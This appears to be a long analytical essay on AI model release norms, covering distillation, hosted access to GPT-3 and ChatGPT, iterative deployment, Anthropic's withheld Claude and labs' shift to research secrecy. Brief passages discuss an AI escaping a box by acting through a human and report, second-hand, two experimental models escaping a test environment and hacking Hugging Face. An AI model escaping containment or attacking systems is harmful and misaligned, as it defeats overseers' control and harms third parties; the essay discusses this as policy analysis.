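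People who obtain a model can improve it to some extent. Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, was a better chatbot than the original and cost a few hundred dollars to make. But this kind of fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses the ability it already has, and it has not turned a downloaded model into the best in the world.

Distillation is a more serious challenge to Alexander's argument, because it lets a company with less computing power use the models of a company with more to improve its own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. A gap of that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

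DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its R1 model, and one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%. About 4 billion tokens of answers are enough to distil R1 this way. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens. Google has complained of similar behaviour, and Fast Company Middle East reports that one party allegedly sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts.

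Distillation has limits, though. The smallest of those models, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 28.9% on the same competition. Distilled models may also do better on the tests they were trained for than on other work. A developer that wants strong reasoning still has to run a lot of trial-and-error training itself. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably cuts a tenfold disadvantage several-fold but does not remove it. Copying the leaders' methods helps less, since the leaders can copy back. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, which is most of the average lag that Epoch AI has measured.

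Distillation also requires answers from the original model to train on. Rivals can collect these if a company sells access to the model, however well it guards the weights, but they get few or none if only the company's staff or a few partners can use it. Early writers had no reason to consider this trade-off, because they assumed that a closed system would have no public users.

Expectation 3 therefore holds for the leader's abilities but not for its position. A leak, an open release or a distilled copy gives others roughly what the leader had some months ago. It does not give them the chips and staff to build the next model, and the leader's advantage may grow if companies with more computing power can run more AI systems as researchers. This is some comfort to people worried about careless rivals, but not to people worried about criminals, because a criminal only needs a model good enough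 for the crime.

Even a lead over rivals offers limited reassurance. Bostrom's careful developer needed six months to make its system safe, but the leading models are now only about four months ahead, on average, of models that anyone can download. The leaders' lead over one another is often even shorter, and it matters more in a race.

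## Selling access while keeping the model private

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 without giving customers its weights, and in November 2022 it opened ChatGPT to the public, again without releasing the weights. Few safety writers before 2020 had considered that a developer might keep a model private and still let millions of people use it. Hosted access is therefore the main test of expectation 2, which was that a withheld model would be kept secret or shared only with a few vetted users.

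### How a developer controls a model it rents out

A customer's program sends text to the developer's server, along with a key that identifies the customer's account. The server checks that the account is active and within its quota. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, may then screen the text for forbidden subjects. If the request passes, the model writes an answer, which the developer can also check before sending it back. The developer can log the exchange, look for patterns across many requests, and close the accounts of customers who break the rules.

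The Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane named this kind of arrangement "structured access" and compared it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) pointed out that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer that publishes only some of the information gives people either too little to run the model or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot that often gave offensive replies, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot.

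Structured access needs limits on who may use a model and for what, which Shevlane called use controls. It also has to stop people from retraining the model or building their own version, because otherwise they can remove the limits. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access. OpenAI's smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded them could modify them.

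### GPT-3 and its waiting list

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it: revenue, the difficulty of running such a large model, and control over misuse. Only the last concerned safety. OpenAI wrote that an API "feels inherently safer" because the company could broaden access over time and withdraw it if an application turned out to be harmful. The other two reasons favoured the same decision, and a company that cared only about money would probably have kept the weights too, so the decision does not show how much safety mattered.

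The API started as a free two-month private trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Early users included Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications and agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

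Customers needed a second approval before they could launch anything built on GPT-3. OpenAI's reviewers asked how risky the product was, who would use it and what the customer planned to do about misuse. They were most worried about open-ended products, which let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. A customer could make a product safer by limiting the length of the output, keeping it to one topic or having a person check it.

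Shevlane described how a customer might build a chatbot that only discussed mathematics. The customer's program would place a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines to answer a question about the 1996 presidential election because it isn't about mathematics. GPT-3 continues the text it is given, so it should decline other off-topic questions in the same way. OpenAI's documentation suggested that the company would probably accept this chatbot. But OpenAI was keen to stop customers from building a chatbot that would talk about anything, though it released one itself a year later.

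VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021. On 18 November 2021, after 17 months of limiting access to developers it had vetted, OpenAI ended the waiting list in the countries it served. It said better safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). It still reviewed applications before launch, and it prohibited spam, malware, adult content and text for political campaigns.

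### What OpenAI learned by watching customers

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) contains the best early evidence that hosting a model helps its developer understand misuse. OpenAI had caught hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies, uses its original assessment had given less prominence.

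OpenAI also capped the length of GPT-3's answers, because people running earlier propaganda campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a few customers generate longer text, it found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules. The company came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading material were the greater danger.

If OpenAI had published the weights, it would have learned much less about any of this. But "hundreds" counts only the people it caught, and some of the most important effects do not show up in a log of requests. For instance, OpenAI thought its models might already be affecting jobs significantly but admitted that it did not understand the net effect, and its internal studies of social impact had often "raised more questions than answers".

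Customers also greatly preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3. OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT to follow users' intentions as part of its research on long-term safety, not to make money. Writers who feared a race had mostly treated safety work as slowing developers down, but here it improved the product. OpenAI warned that this would not always happen, since more powerful systems may take longer to test and make safe.

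### What hosting cannot prevent

Brundage, Avin and colleagues had raised most of the difficulties in 2018, when they discussed central access licensing in an appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They explained that a provider could limit how fast customers used a service, which would make mass fraud less profitable, and compared this to an old proposal to discourage spam by making each email slightly costly to send. They also asked how well a provider could recognise malicious use, and whether people without access could build the technology themselves.

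Malicious use is hard to recognise because the same request can have an innocent or a criminal purpose. A polite email asking someone to confirm an account number might come from a bank or a fraudster. The provider sees the text but usually not what the customer does with it. It can refuse to write malware, but it has more trouble with a criminal who asks for a series of small, ordinary tasks.

People without access can increasingly use a downloaded model instead. If a comparable open-weight model appears four months after a hosted one, the host's rules stop only criminals who are unwilling to wait or switch. Hosting can still make criminals' work harder, because the newest models are usually better and running a large one privately takes expensive equipment.

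Hosting also leaves a model open to distillation. Shevlane suggested quotas as a defence, but these work only if accounts are hard to obtain. Suppose a rival wants 4 billion tokens of a model's answers and each account can collect a million a day. This would take 11 years with one account but four days with a thousand. A developer that approves every customer by hand might notice a thousand related accounts, while one that lets anybody sign up has to rely on software to find them.

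The developer can also misuse the model. Some people at the 2017 workshop behind the *Malicious Use* report thought concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI, although the report left it out of scope. Hosting a model concentrates power more than publishing it does, because one company decides who may use the model and can change that decision.

Shevlane replied that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. He added that publishing may help the powerful most, since an employee can't use AI to monitor the boss. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. This is a good reason not to assume that open models make people equal, but it does not show that a company with a commercial interest will choose fairly until such rules exist. Governments may not be neutral either. In June 2026, an American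 order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, which shows that whoever controls the company can control everyone's access.

### ChatGPT and the end of vetting

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI usually expanded access in steps. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) describes how the company did this with DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In March 2022 OpenAI gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. It added 1,000 people a week in April and more than a million after it began charging in the summer. By September anyone could sign up, and 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day.

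OpenAI skipped these steps with ChatGPT. On 30 November 2022 it put the chatbot on a public website as a free "research preview" and said it wanted feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses. Its staff later told MIT Technology Review that they had not expected it to be so popular. Altman announced within a week of the release that more than a million people had used it. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

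ChatGPT was the kind of open-ended chatbot that OpenAI had discouraged its customers from building. By then the company relied less on choosing its users and more on training the model to refuse certain requests, along with filters and monitoring. That change made mass use possible, because people can't review 100 million users the way they can review 300 applications.

Use also became cheaper. In early 2023 OpenAI let developers build ChatGPT's model into their own products. It announced in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that it had cut ChatGPT's running costs by 90% since December and would pass on the savings. Commercial providers have a strong reason to make every kind of use as cheap as they can, which works against the hope of Brundage, Avin and colleagues that a central provider could make large-scale abuse uneconomical.

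### How the second expectation did

Expectation 2 was wrong. From late 2021 until Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, developers of leading closed models usually kept the weights secret but let almost anyone use the models. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about any of its earlier language models, but still sold access to it to anyone who would pay.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues saw that a developer could offer access to a model while keeping the model itself private. They wrote that centralised access could even allow "universal access" to an ability without giving bad actors the underlying technology. But they offered the idea as a question for research, and even people who worked on their report gave it little attention. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), a summary by Clark, Amodei and Michael Page, mentioned sharing some research with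 a small set of trusted organisations but left out centralised access.

Most early writers did not foresee companies selling access to a private model, for two reasons. They were thinking about systems so powerful that any use would be dangerous, so keeping the weights private while selling the answers would have seemed pointless. They also said little about who would pay. MIRI's 2017 strategy summary, which Bensinger quoted below Yudkowsky's list of requirements, included "requisite resource levels" among the conditions for a safe project, but a project that keeps its system isolated has nothing to sell. OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for the API, and the cost of training later models strengthened that reason.

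The mistake affects the rest of the case for secrecy. Alexander and Bostrom wanted careful developers to avoid helping careless ones. A developer that hides its methods but sells access to its model withholds some technical help, but it also shows rivals what is worth building, gives them the model's answers to train on and raises money for its own next model. All three can make the race between developers closer, which is the opposite of what secrecy was supposed to do.

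### The air-gapped room and the commercial cloud

Yudkowsky's 2017 requirements included a server room with no connection to outside networks. GPT-3 instead ran exclusively on Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud service, as AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported. Developers have since made many models into agents, which carry out a task over many steps by browsing the web, running code and using other programs.

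In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that sceptics told them, about fifteen years earlier, that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Developers now train models on internet-connected computers, and companies such as Microsoft and Apple sell AI that can see people's emails, photos and calendars. Yudkowsky and Soares call the old idea of keeping AI in a box "rather quaint".

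The failed forecast therefore came mostly from the sceptics. Yudkowsky had recommended an air gap, but he didn't predict that companies would use one, and he never thought it would be enough. He and Soares argue that a completely sealed AI is safe but useless. They then imagine an AI that can talk only to one person, Alice, who builds the inventions it describes. She can't fully understand them, or nobody would need the AI, so the AI can act on the world through her. This argument is convincing for a superintelligence with bad intentions but weaker for today's models, which often fail in clumsier ways that a barrier could stop.

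Before he ran an AI company, Altman also suggested that governments could require developers to work only on air-gapped computers beyond "a certain checkpoint". He made the suggestion in a 2015 blog post, quoted in MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, but doubted that it would prevent anything except accidents, because people would always be the weak link.

Neither Altman nor Yudkowsky defined the checkpoint precisely enough to tell when a model had passed it. Preventing accidents would still have had some value. According to a Wall Street Journal summary posted in the forum thread *OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, two experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. One user in the thread wondered why OpenAI had not fully air-gapped such a risky test.

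### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI defends early public release with a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases increasingly capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. In a 2023 statement, which it quoted in its 2024 comment to the American government, OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It said it had to learn from real users because it could not predict every beneficial use or abuse of its technology.

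Arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 100,000. A test with 200 people would have about a 0.2% chance of including even one case. The developer should expect about 15 cases among 1.5 million users, but about 1,000 if it releases the model to 100 million people straight away. This favours wide use over a small trial, but also widening use gradually.

Altman made a broader case in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He had sent a draft to a critic, who published a marked-up version in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. The critic thought Altman had changed some wording to allow for other views but had not engaged with the main disagreements. One reader took the essay to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop continuous deployment and reassess if things went badly.

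OpenAI set out the argument most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. The company explained that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump, when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were true, developers could only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with great caution. OpenAI had since come to see AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, each system teaches developers how to handle the next, and the public has time to adapt.

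The company therefore argued that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It called ChatGPT's release a Rorschach test, meaning that people saw in it what they already believed. Those who expected AI to advance in a sudden jump thought the release had made it more dangerous, while those who expected gradual progress saw the release as a chance to learn.

Some people in the safety community became more sympathetic to OpenAI's policy of deploying early. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the policy seemed "less crazy" than before, because it gave the world longer to take AI seriously before people lost control of it. The post also said rivals would have started catching up whenever somebody released a model like ChatGPT.

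In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment for current models but thought OpenAI had misdescribed the dispute over ChatGPT. He thought the release mattered most because it set off a surge of spending and interest in AI and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. He is right that people can worry about those effects whether they expect sudden or gradual progress. Bostrom's 2017 argument about races does not assume a sudden jump either.

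### Brundage's objection

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of the old approach, saying it had treated the model with "outsized caution" because it was practising for a sudden jump to AGI. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

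Brundage argued that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said that no part of the decision had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He praised most of the statement but feared that its passage on GPT-2 put the burden of proof on anyone who was worried. He said a company with that attitude would keep releasing models until somebody produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he called very dangerous for advanced AI.

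The record mostly supports Brundage. In 2019 OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because propagandists and spammers could misuse it, a danger that does not depend on how AGI arrives. OpenAI's 2024 comment, made a year before the disputed statement, also supports him. In it, the company described GPT-2's staged release as an experiment that gave it the confidence to publish the full model, and said it had seen the benefits of iterative deployment "over and over again", for published weights as well as products.

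Brundage's account is a little too simple, though. OpenAI did not announce staged release until three months after it withheld the model. It also hoped to encourage publication norms, so practising for later systems was part of its purpose. That does not show that its staff expected a sudden jump, because people can also practise for a danger that arrives gradually.

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, and Brundage declined to add anything. The company seems to have edited the passage at some point. Mowshowitz quoted a version in which OpenAI treated GPT-2 with caution "disproportionate" to its apparent power and "didn't release the model". The other version has "outsized" caution and reads that the company "initially" didn't release it. Adding "initially" makes the passage more accurate, but there is no evidence that OpenAI added it in response to Brundage.

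### What iterative deployment needs in order to work

A developer can learn safely from public use only if it can see the harms, undo them and catch them while they are small. Hosted access helps with all three, though it doesn't guarantee any of them, so the case for learning from public use is much stronger for ChatGPT than it would be for published weights.

OpenAI could see spam and banned political content in its customers' requests, but not what happened to the text afterwards. Slow changes in employment or public trust have too many causes to trace to one product. Developers would learn even less from a model that hides its behaviour. If harm goes undetected, a long record without incidents gives the developer unjustified confidence.

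A developer can switch off a hosted model, but it cannot undo fraud already committed with the model, delete the answers rivals have collected from it, or reverse what other companies have learned about the demand for chatbots. Switching it off also becomes more expensive as customers build businesses on it. GPT-2's release was less reversible because OpenAI could withhold the next size but could not recall the sizes it had published.

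Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with small changes each time. He was not convinced that the changes between OpenAI's systems would be that small. Mowshowitz listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1 among the releases that had felt like sudden advances. MIRI added in its response that gradual progress can still be fast. OpenAI itself expected AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to change it more than the previous five centuries had. Even smooth progress can be too fast for anyone to learn from one model before the next arrives.

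The number of people who can use a model matters as much as the model's size. Moving from approved applications to a free public chatbot increased exposure much more than it changed the technology. OpenAI's later experience suggests a safer way to learn how models fail. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model trained to work on long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

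OpenAI concluded that this reinforced the value of iterative deployment. It is good evidence for trying a model on real work before a wide release, but the company learned these lessons from limited internal use. Mowshowitz distinguishes between open and closed iterative deployment, and thinks developers can be bolder with the closed kind because they have better options if something goes wrong. He also argues that iterative deployment makes sense only if a developer uses it partly to work out when to stop.

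*Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog, states that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to control it reliably. In a 2025 statement, the company wrote that if risks became unacceptable it might limit a model to trusted users, or release technologies developed by the AI "rather than the AI itself". That last option is close to MIRI's 2017 hope that a careful project would use its AGI only for a few protective tasks.

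## Why other developers did not adopt withholding as a norm

Other developers also kept language models private after GPT-2, but few did so for OpenAI's reasons, and the best-known cases ended within months of ChatGPT's launch. From 2019 to 2022, a large company seemed to lose little by keeping a chatbot unreleased, because nobody knew how many people wanted one. Those years therefore did not really test whether developers would follow a norm of withholding when they had more to lose.

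### Who held models back and who published them

Two of the first groups to build models like GPT-2 published them. In May 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington announced Grover, which wrote convincing fake news articles. They wanted to learn how to detect such articles. They initially gave the largest version only to people who filled in a form, but in September they let anyone download it, having found that such models were also the best detectors of machine-written text.

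Salesforce, a business software company, published its language model CTRL the same month. CTRL had 1.6 billion weights, slightly more than the GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding, and users could set the style of its text with a code word. Salesforce had considered much the same risks as OpenAI and had asked for advice from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups. It published a code of conduct with the model.

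Google was more cautious with its chatbot Meena, which *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) introduced that January. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to someone who loves tennis, but it isn't specific because it would fit almost any other remark. Meena's score, the average of the percentages of replies judged sensible and specific, was 79%, compared with 86% for people. MIT Technology Review reported that an earlier prize-winning chatbot scored 56%.

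Google decided against a public demo of Meena because it had not solved the chatbot's problems with safety and bias, though it thought it might share the weights with researchers within months. MIT Technology Review considered the delay sensible. Microsoft had released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within hours it was posting racist and misogynistic messages.

Two weeks after Meena, Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion weights in *Turing-NLG* and offered a private demo to a small group of academics for testing and feedback. The Register (2020) complained that Microsoft had not explained how it tested the model, and a spokesperson would not discuss future plans. Microsoft hinted at opportunities for itself and its customers, so it may have been protecting a product as much as the public. VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders had at first seen GPT-2, Meena and Turing-NLG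 only in private demos.

DeepMind waited longer to announce its model. It had trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, by December 2020 but announced it only a year later. It published a long paper on the model and its possible harms but did not release the weights.

Google announced another chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 and had a technical reason to think it was not ready. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that making the model bigger improved its conversation but improved safety and factual accuracy less. Both improved significantly when Google fine-tuned the model on annotated examples and let it consult outside sources. Google let a few outsiders try LaMDA, including the novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a writing assistant based on it. He found the assistant of little use but believed Google was being thoughtful.

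The table lists these decisions and the later ones that matter most for the question of a norm.

| Announced or launched | Model | Developer | What outsiders got at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Grover | Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington | Weights, but the largest version only on request |
| September 2019 | CTRL | Salesforce | Weights |
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | A paper |
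| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | A private demo for some academics |
| May 2021 | LaMDA | Google | Limited tests |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | A paper |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | Weights, for researchers on request |
| March 2023 | Claude | Anthropic | Hosted access |
| March 2023 | Bard | Google | Hosted access, with a waiting list |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Weights, for nearly anyone |
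| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | Weights, for anyone |

Google worried at least as much about what its chatbots would say as about what people would do with them, which had been OpenAI's concern with GPT-2. Gizmodo reported that in December 2022 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that releasing such models too quickly could damage the company's reputation. That reason for holding back disappears once people start to think the company has fallen behind.

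### Proposals for shared rules

OpenAI said in November 2019 that it hoped its staged release would be "useful to developers of future powerful models". According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Clark had described staged release to Congress that June as a prototype for responsible norms. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release achieved little for GPT-2, because the model was easy to copy, but might set a precedent.

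Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone made the most careful early proposals in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019). They recommended that AI researchers work with experts on each kind of harm, hold regular workshops at major conferences, and set up institutions to manage restricted releases, but they did not argue for a particular rule about what to publish. A researcher who wants to share a model only with trustworthy people has to check identities, draw up agreements and follow up on complaints, and most researchers have neither the time nor the training. An institution could do this work for them all, but the leading developers never handed their release decisions to one.

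OpenAI also joined a Partnership on AI project on publication norms, which led to six recommendations in 2021. Under these, researchers would describe the possible harms of their work in their papers, managers would consider those harms earlier, and conferences would review them. The recommendations mostly covered how to discuss and assess risk, and were little help to a company deciding whether to withhold a finished model.

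By then conferences had little influence over the most important release decisions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a product on its own website, and no reviewer had to approve it. The Partnership's recommendations were voluntary, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring them.

According to The Decoder, staged release did not catch on, and the industry chose to secure its models and then release them. Developers began to hire people to attack their models before launch, publish safety evaluations and train models to refuse dangerous requests. These practices became a norm of a kind, and some of them came from people who had worked on GPT-2. In August 2019 OpenAI had predicted that staged release and private sharing with partners would become a foundation of responsible publication. Testing by selected outsiders before launch did become common, but publishing a model in successive sizes to look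 for misuse did not. As a forecast about withholding, expectation 5 had failed by the end of 2022, when even OpenAI had put its newest model on a free public website.

### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

One company, Anthropic, did withhold a model because it feared a race, as Alexander and Bostrom might have wished. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for Time, puts the end of training in the summer. Anthropic then had about 50 employees. Amodei, its chief executive, knew that Claude could make the company rich and famous, but told Perrigo that he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

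OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. This is a reasonable argument for a single company, since a second chatbot does less to start a race than the first. But the argument depends on what other developers have released, and it would apply even if Claude had not become any safer. If every company reasons this way, the least cautious one determines when they all release their models.

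Amodei has since estimated, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that the delay gained roughly six months. In a February 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he said that "probably the world gained a few months". He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and thought it had probably given away the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo estimates that it cost billions of dollars.

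Withholding Claude probably delayed the race by closer to three months than six, because ChatGPT's release started it regardless of what Anthropic did. These accounts come mostly from Amodei, and the story has been useful to his company. Many people in the AI safety community took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money. Even so, few companies have given up as much to avoid a race, and Amodei told Perrigo that the decision was "not totally clear-cut".

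He also called the situation a "one-time overhang". In 2022 only a few companies knew how good chatbots had become. Once the public learned this from ChatGPT, Anthropic had nothing more to gain by hiding it.

### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google provides the best evidence for expectation 4, because one of its executives explained the company's policy shortly before competition changed it. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes a November 2022 interview with Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research. Ghahramani asked whether Google should let people produce text and images "en masse without any controls", and answered, "no, not at this stage". He did not think it would be responsible for Google to drive that change. OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later.

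Google's management reacted within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* describes a "code red" in which the company moved several departments to work on new AI products. In an internal memo, Google told one team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. The company also created a fast-track review called the Green Lane and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI.

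Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that an employee had warned that Bard's answers could harm people who followed them, and that Google overruled a risk assessment that month. These are press accounts of private events, but they fit what Google did in public. Google was still keeping its chatbots from the public when ChatGPT appeared, almost three years after Meena, and it released Bard less than four months later.

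Rival researchers had not forced Google to release anything during those three years, but a rival product did because it could draw away Google's users. O'Brien also explains that Google was slow at first because it earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that invented answers could damage that business without adding much to it. A start-up had no such business to protect. Alexander had expected the most careless developer to set the pace, but a developer may also go first because it has less to lose from a mistake.

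Google's caution also led Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, who had helped build LaMDA, to leave and found a chatbot company called Character.ai. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology in a deal that brought both men back, according to Fortune (2026). Shazeer left again in 2026 to join OpenAI.

### What a laboratory gains and loses by waiting

Amodei compared his 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. Suppose a laboratory and its rival have similar unreleased models. The invented numbers below show how well the laboratory does in each case.

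| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory waits | 3 | 0 |
| Laboratory releases | 5 | 1 |

If the rival waits, the laboratory can win the whole market by releasing, which is worth 5, while waiting is worth 3. If the rival releases, the laboratory gets a share of the market, worth 1, by releasing too, and nothing by waiting. It should therefore release whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

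A laboratory that cares about safety may value the extra time for its own sake. Suppose this raises the value of both waiting from 3 to 6. Waiting is now the best reply to a rival that waits, but releasing is still the best reply to one that releases. If the laboratory assigns probability p to no rival releasing, waiting is worth 6p and releasing is worth 5p + (1 − p), so it should wait only if p is more than 50%.

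The more rivals a laboratory has, the less reason it has to wait. If each rival independently has a 75% chance of waiting, the chance that two rivals both wait is 56%, and the laboratory should wait too. With three rivals, the chance that all of them wait falls to 42%, and the laboratory should release its model. A sincere promise to wait from one company therefore achieves little if there are several others.

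Bostrom's argument has the same structure, but the loss he describes is worse. In his example, a developer pauses for six months to finish its safety work, and a less careful rival takes the lead and perhaps control of the future. Anthropic's delay was about as long, but it mainly lost a market and remained technically competitive. Perrigo writes that Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public.

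Anthropic also delayed only the release, and could keep studying and improving its models. Bostrom's developer has to stop making its system smarter, which is a greater sacrifice, and no leading laboratory had tried it in 2022. Waiting put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage but was still possible, so the strict version of expectation 4 is too strong. The weaker version, that competition makes developers release sooner than they think wise, describes Google well.

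Bostrom blamed openness for close races, while Altman expected a race whether or not anyone published. Anthropic's case supports Altman's view, since the company had kept its work on making models more capable mostly unpublished and still gained only a few months. It is an imperfect test, because Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and both companies started with the same knowledge. Bostrom had listed staff changing jobs as one way ideas spread. In the later and cleaner case of o1, OpenAI kept its training method secret, and DeepSeek still matched the model within months.

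### Public products and secret methods

As companies opened their products to the public, they stopped explaining how they made them. In 2017 Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. Google's research division published nearly 500 studies from 2019 to early 2023. In February 2023, Dean told his staff to hold off on sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

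FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports that Google would now release a paper only after using the findings in its own products. One reason was a concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. They had, since GPT is based on the transformer (the T in its name), a design that Google researchers introduced in a 2017 paper.

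The next month OpenAI published its GPT-4 report, which left out the model's size and training method. OpenAI planned to share further details with third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Sutskever told The Verge, in an interview that FOX Business quotes, that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely, and that if AGI would be as powerful as he believed, "it just does not make sense to open-source".

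DeepMind later tightened its publication rules again. By April 2025 it had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

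Both changes happened because language models had become commercially valuable. Before ChatGPT, nobody was making much money from the knowledge in a paper on language models, but afterwards the same paper could help a competitor take customers. Hosted access let companies sell a model's answers while revealing much less about how to build it, so they could profit most by making the product widely available and keeping the research private. Sutskever's 2016 distinction between the fruits of AI and the science hinted at this arrangement, but nobody before 2020 described hundreds of millions of people using systems whose construction was a trade secret.

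Expectation 1 was therefore right about research at the leading American companies and wrong about access. Safety writers had also hoped that developers would keep dangerous methods private but share safety information freely, and competition has discouraged such sharing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model, although it had promised at an international summit to report on its models' abilities and risks. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic has been more open about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei says the company has published all of its work in that field.

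### Whether researchers' careers kept laboratories open

If Bostrom was right about researchers' ambitions, a laboratory that stopped publishing should have lost its best people to more open rivals.

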